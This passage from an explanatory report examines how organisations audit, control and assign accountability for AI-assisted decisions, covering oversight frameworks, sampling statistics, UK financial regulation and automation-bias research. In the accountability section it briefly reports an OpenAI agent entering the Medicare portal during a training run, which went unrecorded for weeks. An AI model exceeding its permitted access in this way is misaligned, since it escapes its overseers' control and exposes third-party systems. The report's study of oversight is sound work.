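5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has remedied the problem. The team can appeal to a review board.

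The required depth of understanding depends on the subject.

| Tier | Subjects | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the software, process followed | For every question, at least one person can answer adequately |
| Familiarity | Key findings, analysis of results | For every question, at least one person can show that they gave it due consideration |
| Limited | Inner workings of the AI model, root causes of its behaviour | Nobody has to understand more than the field does |

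The team answers collectively, because no single person understands every part of a large project. Bodkin and colleagues also want to protect individuals from discipline or worse performance reviews after a failure, since people who fear punishment have more reason to bluff.

Under ISA 230, a spoken explanation is inadequate unless a written record supports it. That made sense when the main danger was that auditors would invent reasons after the event. Now that AI can write the record, comprehension audits give more weight to live answers without AI, which are better evidence that a person understands the work. An organisation needs both, because the record shows what the person claimed at the time and the answers show whether she understands it.

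The number of audits needed to find a failure depends on how common failures are. If a share *f* of the work would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* random audits is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance. With a rate of 5%, it takes 90. If all 17 audits pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 16%, at 95% confidence. These figures assume that the auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only half, the company would need 35 audits instead of 17.

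Nobody has yet tested comprehension audits in practice, and Bodkin and colleagues call the lack of real-world experience a meaningful limitation. Their two worked examples are fictional, and were generated by an AI model and then edited by the researchers. They propose a three-month pilot of 22 audits at a leading AI company, which would take auditors about 1,000 hours and staff 150 hours. One criterion for success is that auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time.

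Agreement between auditors wouldn't show that they can detect a lack of understanding, since two auditors could both believe a fluent bluffer. Bodkin and colleagues accept that if the pilot finds no gaps, the staff may understand their work well or the audits may be missing the gaps. To distinguish the two, the company could ask a few engineers to study another team's project for a day and then pose in an audit as the people who did it. The share of impostors who fail would be the audit's detection rate.

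It is also unproven that people who can explain their work catch more faults in it. Expecting to be questioned may help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. An organisation could test the link by comparing reviewers' results in comprehension audits with the share of seeded errors they catch.

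Full audits take about 45 hours of auditors' time each, which is too long for ordinary decisions. An insurer could use a much shorter version. Each month, an experienced colleague would pick 20 recently approved claims and spend ten minutes asking the reviewer about each one. The reviewer could consult the original documents but not the AI's summary or her own note. This would take each of them a little over three hours a month. The colleague should ask within a few days of the decision, because a reviewer who can't explain it six months later may just have forgotten it.

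## Control frameworks and whether controls work in operation

Questioning a reviewer about 20 claims a month shows how well she understands those claims. Organisations also need to know whether a whole system of checks works, and auditors and regulators usually assess this by examining controls. A control is a procedure meant to prevent an error or to detect it in time. A spending limit on an AI agent is a control, and so is a manager's review of what the agent has done.

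Design effectiveness is whether a control would work if people carried it out as described. Operating effectiveness is whether people carried it out and it worked over a period such as a year.

Suppose a wholesaler has 40 bank accounts. Each month an AI agent reconciles each account by comparing the wholesaler's own record with the bank's statement. It explains the differences it can and lists the rest. A finance manager reviews the 40 reconciliations, investigates any listed difference above £10,000, and signs a form.

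This review has at least two faults in its design:

- Every account could be wrong by £9,900, a total of £396,000, without the manager having to investigate anything.
- If the agent wrongly explains a missing £30,000 as a payment still on its way, the difference never reaches the list, and she has no reason to look for it.

She could follow the procedure perfectly all year and miss both kinds of error. The wholesaler therefore lowers the threshold to £1,000 and gives her the bank statements and the agent's explanations as well as its list.

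The design is now reasonable, but the review can still fail in operation. The manager signs the form in all twelve months. In March she comes back from holiday and signs 40 reconciliations in ten minutes. In August she asks the agent about each difference and accepts its answers without opening a document. The control failed in both months, but the signatures look the same as those for the other ten.

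### Why a signature proves little

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the US. In *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), which covers audits of companies' controls over financial reporting, its staff wrote that confirming that somebody signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the control is effective. A missing signature is much more informative, since it suggests that nobody finished the review.

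The staff wrote the alert because auditors kept getting this kind of work wrong. In their 2010 inspections, PCAOB inspectors examined 309 audits by eight large firms. In 46 of them (15%), the firm didn't have enough evidence for its opinion on the company's controls. In 39 of those 46, it also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the financial statements, partly because auditors who rely on controls check the figures less. A firm's lack of evidence doesn't mean that the company's controls had failed.

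The alert includes an example of a better test. Managers at four branches compare each month's expenses with the previous year's and with a forecast, investigate large differences, and discuss them with the chief financial officer. The auditor repeats some of the analyses with the same information and compares her findings with the branch manager's. She also examines what happened in some of the meetings and whether anyone corrected the errors.

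An auditor could test the wholesaler's review in much the same way:

1. Pick several months and obtain the bank statements, the agent's explanations and its list for each.
2. Work out independently which differences the manager should have investigated.
3. Compare these with the ones she did investigate, and find out which documents she used.
4. Check that her conclusions were right and that somebody corrected the accounts.

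The number of months matters. If the auditor picks two at random, she has a 68% chance of missing both March and August.

The PCAOB requires auditors to test a control directly, so they cannot assume a review worked just because the final accounts contain no errors. Clean accounts, like a low incident count, may only mean that the agent made few mistakes.

The auditor also has to test the information that the manager relies on. Inspectors found that some firms had tested a review without testing the computer-generated reports behind it, or the queries that selected the data for those reports. The agent's list of unexplained differences is a report of this kind. The auditor has to start from the bank statements to test whether the list is complete, as she would when testing an audit trail.

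PCAOB staff also distinguish reviews by their precision. A review of each account is generally more precise than a review of the total, where a £50,000 error in one account can cancel out an opposite error in another. A review against a budget may be precise enough for routine costs such as rent, but not for figures that are complex or hard to predict. A manager asked to glance at an AI agent's monthly totals could therefore carry out the review every month and still almost never find a wrong payment.

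The alert is staff guidance from 2013 and creates no rules. It covers only controls over financial reporting, where an auditor can often establish the right answer from a document. But the argument about signatures applies just as well to approving a claim or a code change.

### What the main frameworks require

Several general frameworks set out the controls organisations should have over AI, or over their work as a whole. They differ mainly in legal force and in what an outside assessor can conclude from them.

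ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and processes through which an organisation governs its use of AI. An organisation must assess its risks, choose and justify its controls, monitor the results, and carry out internal audits. An independent body can then certify it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. The voluntary framework groups the work of managing AI risk under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Its recommendations include defining, assessing and documenting processes for human oversight, and regularly assessing whether existing controls are effective.

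Many listed companies assess their controls over financial reporting using *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* (2013), published by COSO, a group of five US accounting, auditing and finance associations. The framework predates generative AI. Companies using it assess whether each part of internal control is "present and functioning", which corresponds closely to the distinction between design and operation.

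Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the only one of these that is law. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
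- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

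| Framework | Status | What an assessment can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | The organisation has a working process for governing AI | How many faults its reviewers catch |
| NIST framework | Voluntary, without NIST certification | The organisation has considered the risks and chosen measures | What result counts as good enough |
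| COSO framework | Voluntary, but widely used for financial reporting | Controls are designed properly and operate | How to test a control that depends on a language model |
| Article 14 | Law, with postponed dates | People are able to oversee a high-risk system | How to show that their oversight is effective |

None of the four frameworks sets a minimum detection rate, understandably, because a sensible minimum for spotting misspelt names would be far too low for wrongly refused loans. But two insurers could then both hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if reviewers caught 90% of faulty decisions at one and 30% at the other. The certificate would be more informative if each insurer set its own minimum and gave the certifying auditor evidence of meeting it.

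### Checklists or experiments

In a short position paper, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) discuss the gap in Article 14 and describe two ways to test whether an organisation complies. An assessor can work through a checklist, or run an experiment to measure whether reviewers overseeing the system notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

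A checklist can confirm that controls exist without measuring how well they work. Suppose a bank has ten credit officers who review an AI system's assessments of borrowers. An assessor with a checklist confirms that the officers have been trained and warned about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. Another assessor gives the officers 400 assessments, 40 of them wrong. The officers correct 14 of the 40, a detection rate of 35%.

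The checklist mostly tests design, and only the parts of the design that it lists. Langer and colleagues point out that such a list could go on forever, with items such as the officers' skills and the length of their shifts. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if an organisation can justify it afterwards.

Experiments take time and people who know how to run them, which a small company may not have. A result for credit officers may not apply to recruiters, and nobody has settled when to repeat a test, for example after a software update or a change of staff. Some outputs also have no agreed right answer. Two experts may disagree about whether a decision was fair, because some definitions of fairness conflict.

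Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. That would save money, but the bank's checklist gave a clear result, so it would not have led to an experiment. It seems better to choose where to experiment by how much harm a missed error could do. A checklist is still useful as a first step, because it can show that a control such as a stop button is missing before anyone tries to measure how well officers use it.

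### Rules for models, and their limits

Banks have a longer tradition of testing the models they use to set prices and estimate losses. SR 11-7, guidance that US bank regulators issued in 2011, describes validation as examining whether a model is conceptually sound, monitoring it in use, and comparing its predictions with what happened. The Bank of England's supervisors have published similar expectations for UK banks.

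Generative AI is hard to validate with traditional methods. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports on three discussions in late 2025 with large international banks, smaller and UK-focused banks, and insurers. Several participants said their traditional validation couldn't continue in its current form as generative AI and agents spread, because it depends on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. Several also wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do.

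These firms would benefit from lighter validation, and the summary doesn't identify who said what. Their argument is still plausible, because nobody can explain a large language model's answer the way a bank can explain each term in a formula for loan losses.

If a bank's model risk guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI, complying with it is not evidence that the bank controls its chatbots and agents, so the bank has to show that separately. If firms stop trying to understand a model's inner workings before release, they need to monitor its results more closely afterwards.

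### What UK financial firms report

The best recent figures on this come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the FCA and published on 26 October. It received 196 responses, but most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Whittaker (2026) notes in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* that the survey was voluntary. Firms that use a lot of AI, or are proud of how they govern it, may have been more willing to answer.

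Of the 196 respondents, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024. The mix of firms and the questions changed between the surveys, which may explain part of the rise. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the firms in the full survey had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. In a group of 105 firms, that amounts to 84 with agents and about two with broadly autonomous ones.

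Most firms had the formal parts of a control system. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 94% of firms had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, and 84% had a central forum that governs AI or model risk. But controls were stronger before deployment than after. Firms widely reported human approval, review before release and checks on suppliers, while significantly fewer reported ongoing monitoring, periodic review or tests for data leaks.

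That pattern is worrying because operating effectiveness concerns what happens after release. A firm that approves an AI system carefully in January but doesn't monitor it has little evidence of how its controls worked in June. The survey doesn't compare the same firms' controls before and after their AI use grew, so it can't show that the growth caused the gap. Newly released systems may also not have been running long enough to be due for a periodic review.

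The figures are percentages of firms, and firms differ greatly in how much AI they use. The ten respondents with the most AI systems accounted for 43% of all systems in the survey and 62% of those that firms rated highly material, meaning that a failure would matter a lot. If those ten monitor their systems well, most of the important systems are monitored even if most firms do little monitoring. If they don't, the percentages will make monitoring look better than it is.

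The survey also can't show whether any of these controls work. A firm may answer "yes" to a question about human approval regardless of how much of the work its reviewers read.

The FCA's *AI in financial services*, published on 19 October 2026, gives examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's contact with industry, supervision of firms and testing programmes. These include cases where controls failed or came too late. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, some firms had released AI tools before deciding how to govern them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability.

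One firm that used AI to improve its replies to complaints tested the new wording on a sample of customers, who found it clearer. Other firms assumed that customers would understand AI-written text. The test was small, but it gave direct evidence of a result, which a policy on clear communication wouldn't provide.

The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the regulator thinks many firms are still under-investing in governance, but "many" is hard to interpret without a number. The FCA's examples show what can go wrong but not how often, because firms volunteered for its testing programmes and supervisors may look harder at firms that already worry them. The FCA's publication creates no new expectations, as Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains, and firms have to judge what is proportionate to their own use of AI.

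### Twenty-five items and no failures

An organisation usually has to test a control in operation on a sample. Auditors often test about 25 items for a control that people carry out many times a day. Suppose the insurer requires reviewers to check each claim they open against the policy. An auditor picks 25 reviewed claims at random, examines each closely, and finds that the reviewer made this check every time.

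Passing all 25 tests doesn't show that reviewers always make it. By the formula used for comprehension audits, reviewers who fail to make it in 8.8% of cases would still have a 10% chance of passing every test (0.912^25 ≈ 0.1). The failure rate could therefore be as high as about 9% at 90% confidence, or about 11% at 95% confidence. If the auditor had found one failure, the limit at 90% confidence would rise to about 15%.

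The total number of reviews hardly affects this limit, provided that it is much larger than 25, just as a spoonful is enough to judge the salt in a small or large pot of soup if the soup is stirred first. But the number of failures allowed by the limit grows in proportion to the total number of reviews. The table also uses the insurer's fault rate of 2% to estimate how many of those failures could involve faulty claims.

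| Reviews in the month | Highest failure rate at 90% confidence | Possible failed reviews | Faulty claims among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8.8% | About 440 | About 9 |
| 10,000 | 8.8% | About 880 | About 18 |
| 20,000 | 8.8% | About 1,760 | About 35 |
| 200,000 | 8.8% | About 17,600 | About 350 |

The insurer could expand its reviews from 5,000 to 20,000 a month, still test 25 items, and report the same clean result. To be equally confident that no more than 440 of the 20,000 reviews had failed, the auditor would need a clean sample of about 104. The required sample grows roughly in proportion to the number of reviews.

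Whether the larger sample is worthwhile depends on the insurer's aim. If the insurer wants to know whether a typical customer gets a proper review, it needs the failure rate, and 25 items are as informative about that as before. If it has set aside a fixed sum to compensate customers, it needs to limit the number of failures. These figures are upper limits, and the true number of failures may be zero.

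The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If she only checks for a tick in a box marked "compared with policy", she may recognise very few. If she recognises half of them, the limit doubles to about 18%. Repeating the comparison takes her longer, but 25 thorough tests could easily provide better evidence than 100 checks for a tick.

A random sample can also miss a failure that is confined to one place. Suppose a small team handles 2% of the reviews and never opens a policy. A sample of 25 has about a 60% chance of including none of that team's work. PCAOB inspectors saw a similar mistake in audits of companies with several sites, where audit firms tested some locations and applied the results to the rest without checking that the controls were the same. An organisation that adds teams as its AI use grows should test some items from each team.

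Auditors sometimes test a control in conventional software only once, because a program that correctly blocks one payment above £500 will block the next one unless someone changes the program. This reasoning applies less well to a control that depends on a language model, since the model can give different answers to the same question and may fail only on unusual wording.

### What else growth strains

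An organisation needs an inventory of its AI systems before it can choose which controls to test, and any system missing from the inventory will be left out of the sample. The inventory can become outdated each time the organisation adopts a new tool. Mondaq advises financial firms to map both their own AI use and their exposure through suppliers that depend on AI. Supplier exposure is harder to map because a supplier might add an AI feature to software that an insurer bought years ago, without anyone at the insurer approving an AI system or adding one to the inventory.

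The insurer can check the inventory for completeness as it would an audit trail, by comparing it with an outside source, in this case its software invoices. If the invoices list 50 AI tools and the inventory lists only 42, the missing eight might all be harmless transcription tools, or they might include the system that decides injury claims.

Models also change between tests. PCAOB staff discuss a version of this problem in audits, where auditors test a control mid-year but give an opinion on it as of year-end. Inspectors found audit teams that had tested highly subjective controls three to six months before year-end and then only asked whether anything had changed. Asking can be enough if the risk is low, the first tests were thorough and found no problems, little time has passed and nothing significant has changed. It is unlikely to be enough if any of these conditions is far from met.

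An AI model can change more often than an annual audit allows for. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion of this between people from the industry and regulators. Members said that firms may have limited control over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice. The FCA found that some firms hadn't adapted their monitoring as their systems changed.

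Suppose the insurer's auditor spreads her 25 tests evenly over a year in which the supplier updates the model every month. Each version gets about two tests. Two clean results leave a failure rate of up to 68% at 90% confidence, so she has almost no separate evidence about any one version. Pooling all 25 is reasonable if the updates didn't affect the control, but whether they did is one of the things she is trying to find out. The insurer could instead run each new version on a fixed set of old claims with known answers. That would test the model with little work, but the insurer would still occasionally have to test whether reviewers can spot the new version's mistakes.

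Dependence on suppliers limits what an organisation can test. In the survey, third-party systems made up 39% of the AI systems firms reported and 53% of the highly material ones. For those highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Firms also understood their own systems much better, with 77% relying on deep technical understanding for those and 24% for third-party systems.

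Relying on a supplier's tests can be reasonable, because the supplier knows more about its model than any customer does, and 105 firms repeating the same tests would waste a lot of effort. But the FCA criticised firms that accepted assurances without challenging or testing them. The supplier has an interest in a good result and may have tested the model on work quite unlike the customer's.

When auditors use tests that somebody else carried out, the PCAOB expects them to consider that person's competence and objectivity and to retest some of the work, more where the risk is higher. The insurer could do the same. If the supplier claims that its model reads 98% of claim forms correctly, the insurer could test the model on 200 of its own forms. If the model reads 186 correctly, its accuracy on the insurer's forms is about 93%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 88% to 96%. That interval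 excludes 98%, so the supplier's figure doesn't hold for the insurer's forms, though it may be true of the supplier's own test forms.

Suppliers can't test their customers' reviewers. A supplier can show an insurer that its product displays a warning next to doubtful claims, which is evidence about the design of the control, but only the insurer can find out whether its staff read the warning. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) interprets the FCA's message to mean that firms can't outsource responsibility to technology suppliers. One practical reason for firms not to try is that suppliers can't check how the firms' staff use the controls.

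Reliance on the same few suppliers can also make several controls fail together. The three largest suppliers of access to AI models accounted for 54% of the model-supplier relationships in the survey. If the insurer uses one model to draft decisions, flag unusual claims and choose which cases go to a human reviewer, a single model error could produce a bad draft and prevent both safeguards from catching it. The same could happen when similar models write and review code. PCAOB staff similarly note that faulty IT controls can weaken many other controls at once. An organisation should record which controls depend on each model and test how all of them perform when that model is wrong.

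A supplier can also withdraw a model. The FCA describes one firm that had to redesign its product when the model it relied on was retired, and another that avoided the problem by not depending on a single supplier. Many of the firms in the survey rated their cloud suppliers as both critical and hard to replace, yet only a minority had tested their plans for leaving. A firm with an untested exit plan has a documented control but doesn't know whether it works. The insurer could test its plan by switching a small share of claims to the backup system for a day and measuring how many of those claims its staff could still decide and how many they got wrong.

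## Who answers for AI-assisted decisions

An organisation can test its controls and still not know who has to explain a failure. Many organisations respond by naming an owner for each AI system. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make argues that no AI workflow should run without a named owner.

Naming the person responsible for an AI-assisted decision is a sensible minimum, because nobody can question a person they can't identify. But accountability also requires a forum that questions her and can impose consequences. If the organisation expects her to prevent failures as well as explain them, she needs some control over the work.

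### What a named person needs

In practice the named person needs four things, and real cases show what happens without each of them:

- Knowledge of the work. After an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal, up to 54 days passed before the company recorded the incident. Whoever was in charge of that training run could not have explained or stopped something they didn't know about.
- Authority to stop it. At a large German bank, an AI system made all the loan decisions. Loan officers couldn't override it but had to justify its decisions to customers, according to Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026).
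- Time. By ProPublica's account, which Cigna disputes, the insurer's doctors put their names to denials after an average of 1.2 seconds each.
- A forum that asks. In 2025 an Australian government department published a Deloitte report containing invented references, and they came to light only because an outside academic happened to read it.

The German case shows that people without authority may give false explanations. The system gave reasons such as "unstable financial situation" for customers with a steady income and no open loans. The loan officers didn't understand these reasons and feared that admitting it would make them look less expert. So they cited familiar reasons, such as a weak credit history, even when the system had not used them. Customers could ask a named loan officer, but the officer's answer could be wrong. Some customers noticed the confusion and moved to another bank.

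The officers also lacked the knowledge to tell which decisions were wrong, so an override button alone would not have fixed this. The researchers followed the bank from 2019 to 2025, an unusually long period, but studying one bank can't show how common the problem is.

Few people in an organisation have all four. A director can usually stop a system but may know little about individual decisions, while a reviewer may know the case well but have no power to change the system. It therefore makes sense to name one person who answers for the system's design and limits, and another who answers for each reviewed decision.

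### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the IT system behind automatic penalties for welfare recipients who don't meet job-seeking requirements. The department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed that Deloitte had credited another Sydney academic with a book that doesn't exist. He found up to 20 errors, including references to non-existent research and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment, and alerted the media.

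In October the department published a corrected version without the false material. Deloitte added a disclosure that it had used a generative AI model. It confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong, but did not say whether AI had produced them. It repaid the last instalment of its fee, about A$98,000, which was less than a quarter of the total. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

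Deloitte answered to its client and faced a financial consequence. It is less clear that anyone gave a full account, because the public statements didn't explain who was supposed to check the references or why the check failed. Deloitte told reporters only that it had resolved the matter directly with its client.

The original reference list had 141 entries, and the corrected one had 127. Looking up all 141 would have taken less than ten hours at four minutes each. Deloitte could have done this before delivering the report, and the department before publishing it. As with lawyers' invented citations, a respected name on the document was not evidence that anybody had checked the references.

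The unchanged recommendations are reassuring if they rested on Deloitte's own tests of the IT system rather than on the invented sources. But both organisations had an interest in reaching that conclusion. An independent reviewer could have traced each recommendation to its evidence and reported whether any depended on an invented source.

The changes to the document and its price don't show that Deloitte or the department now checks reports better. To find out, someone would have to sample later reports and count the references that don't exist.

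### Blame that falls on the nearest person

When a system fails, people may blame whoever was closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of a human operator who had little control over the system.

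One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct indicator of one critical water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a headline. But the operators hadn't designed the control room, and the plant's managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

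Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. The local police chief suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charging the safety driver. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

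The same could easily happen in an office. An insurer that gives a reviewer thirty seconds per claim and then disciplines her for wrongly refusing one is punishing her for its own staffing decision.

Elish's own counterexample shows that operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the investigators and the press blamed the software and its manufacturer. Elish suggests this was partly because the accidents had been investigated for months before they became widely known. She chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often operators are unfairly blamed.

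Operators can also deserve blame. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) argues that people who follow a system without consulting readily accessible evidence against it are plausibly negligent. Investigators can therefore ask whether the operator had easy access to such evidence. The reviewer who approved the £4,810 invoice payment had no way to open the invoice, so it would be unfair to call her negligent. It would be much more reasonable if she could have opened the invoice with one click and had ten minutes to do so.

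Elish accepts that people must answer for machines, but objects that "human error" usually means an operator's error and rarely a designer's or manager's. Donna Wilczek, chief product and technology officer at the invoicing software company Basware, told ITPro that accountability "follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". By that rule, the executive who approved an agent's role answers for the role's design, and an employee answers only for the decisions they were actually able to make.

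### Oversight rules that protect flawed systems

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes a more general argument against relying on a person in the loop. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee public-sector algorithms. His argument has three steps:

1. Most evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. They follow wrong advice, and when they override an algorithm they often make the decision worse.
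2. The policies nonetheless reassure politicians and the public that a flawed algorithm is safe to use.
3. So the policies help agencies adopt flawed algorithms, and let leaders and suppliers blame frontline staff for the harm.

Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that assessed job seekers. When critics pointed out the algorithm's limits, the service said it was only a "second opinion" for staff to review.

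A wrongful arrest in Detroit, based on a false facial recognition match, illustrates the third step. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers for how they had investigated, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. That error rate makes it harder to excuse the detective for relying on a single match, but it also raises the question of why the chief let detectives use the system at all.

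Requiring human review of an algorithm's decisions can reduce harm even when reviewers are unreliable, but the effect depends on what the agency would have done without the rule. Suppose an algorithm would make 100 harmful decisions a year, and reviewers would catch 30 of them. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, requiring review cuts the number of harmful decisions from 100 to 70. But if the agency could adopt the algorithm only because the rule made it seem safe, and would otherwise have kept a manual process that made 50 harmful decisions a year, the rule increases the number from 50 to 70. If the manual process made 90, the rule reduces the number from 90 to 70.

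Green's argument therefore depends on how good the old process was and on whether oversight rules lead agencies to adopt systems they would otherwise reject. His cases make that effect plausible but don't measure it. His evidence on reviewers is also mixed. Staff who screened child welfare reports in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors, and Green leaves open how far oversight can improve.

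He wants an agency to justify the algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then to obtain public review and approval. He doesn't want the algorithm to run without a human reviewer. These requirements would put the burden of proof on the people who choose the system and create a forum for questioning it before anyone is harmed. But the forum would need an actual detection rate, not just a persuasive justification.

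### The UK's Senior Managers Regime

Financial regulation provides an example of how to hold an organisation's senior managers personally accountable. The UK introduced the Senior Managers Regime for banks in 2016, after the financial crisis, and later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and a written statement sets out that manager's responsibilities.

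Suppose the invented insurer's AI agent wrongly refuses 300 claims. To hold the head of claims personally liable under the regime's duty of responsibility, the regulator has to show all of the following:

| What the regulator must show | Evidence at the insurer |
|---|---|
| She was a senior manager at the time | Her regulatory approval |
| The firm broke a regulatory requirement | The 300 refusals |
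| She was responsible for that activity | Her statement of responsibilities |
| She did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach | What she knew, asked and did |

The first three are mostly matters of record. AI makes the fourth, the "reasonable steps" test, much harder to apply. If the head of claims received a monthly chart of claims settled and never asked how many were wrong, she would have a weak defence. If she had commissioned a blind recheck, learned that reviewers caught only 60% of faults, and lowered the agent's spending limit until the reviewers improved, she would have a much better one. The 300 claimants would be no better off in the second case. The test is about her conduct, not the result, so passing it doesn't show that oversight worked.

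A case without AI shows how the idea applies to technology from a supplier. In 2018 TSB, a UK bank, moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 under a conduct rule with similar "reasonable steps" wording. It found that he hadn't done enough to make sure TSB supervised the supplier properly, including by getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. A senior manager who accepts an AI supplier's accuracy figure without testing it could face a similar criticism. But the penalty came five years after the failure, so the regime is slow to correct a system that is still making decisions.

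The FCA has kept the regime as it is. The Mills Review found in July 2026 that no firm it spoke to wanted to change the accountability model, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026). This is weak evidence that the model works, since firms might be equally content with a rule that rarely affected them. But many were considering how to keep complying as their use of AI changed. Mills recommended that the FCA clarify how senior managers can show they took reasonable steps when systems act more autonomously. He also argued that personal accountability could stop firms from treating fines as a cost of rapid growth.

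Parliament's Treasury Committee had made a similar request in January 2026. It criticised the authorities' "wait-and-see" approach and asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on how much assurance senior managers need about the AI systems they answer for. The FCA's examples of good and poor practice, published in October, create no new expectations.

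More precise guidance would help managers, but it could also reduce the test to a checklist. A standard based on what a competent manager would do is also weak if hardly any firm measures its reviewers' detection rate, because a manager can then argue that it was reasonable not to measure hers. A regulator could change this by stating that, for AI systems that make important decisions, it expects to see the result of that measurement and what the manager did about it.

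### Does being held accountable make people check?

Accountability might also improve checking. Psychologists began testing this with automated systems long before language models. In Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 students performed a simplified flying task, half with an automated aid that failed to flag six of 100 events. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six events, while those without it missed 0.18. The aid still improved overall performance, from about 84 correct responses to 89.

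In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then found that people made fewer such errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) also reports this result. An employer who holds reviewers accountable for the number of claims they close therefore can't expect the same benefit.

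The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a flight simulator in 1998 and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did make fewer errors, but this finding came from a later analysis of the data. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or pilots who were already careful may have been more likely to say they felt accountable. Telling pilots they will have to justify themselves may also add little, because they already risk losing their licence or their life if they make a mistake.

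Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in people monitoring automation, both with positive results. He also describes Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review of wider research, which found that accountability helps most when people learn about it before they decide and don't know the views of the person who will question them. If they know those views, they can say what that person wants to hear. An insurer could copy these conditions by announcing at the start of each month that someone from outside the team will ask about a few randomly chosen claims.

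In Wilkins's own experiment, 40 participants played a computer game with an automated partner. He told half of them that he would interview them afterwards, and the other half that he was not collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of eleven measures: resources shared and the two players' scores. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The design can't separate the effect of expecting an interview from the effect of believing that anyone was recording the game.

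Lack of a personal stake may explain some automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. All four without it used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while several of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the answer. But experts also know more than online participants, which could explain the difference.

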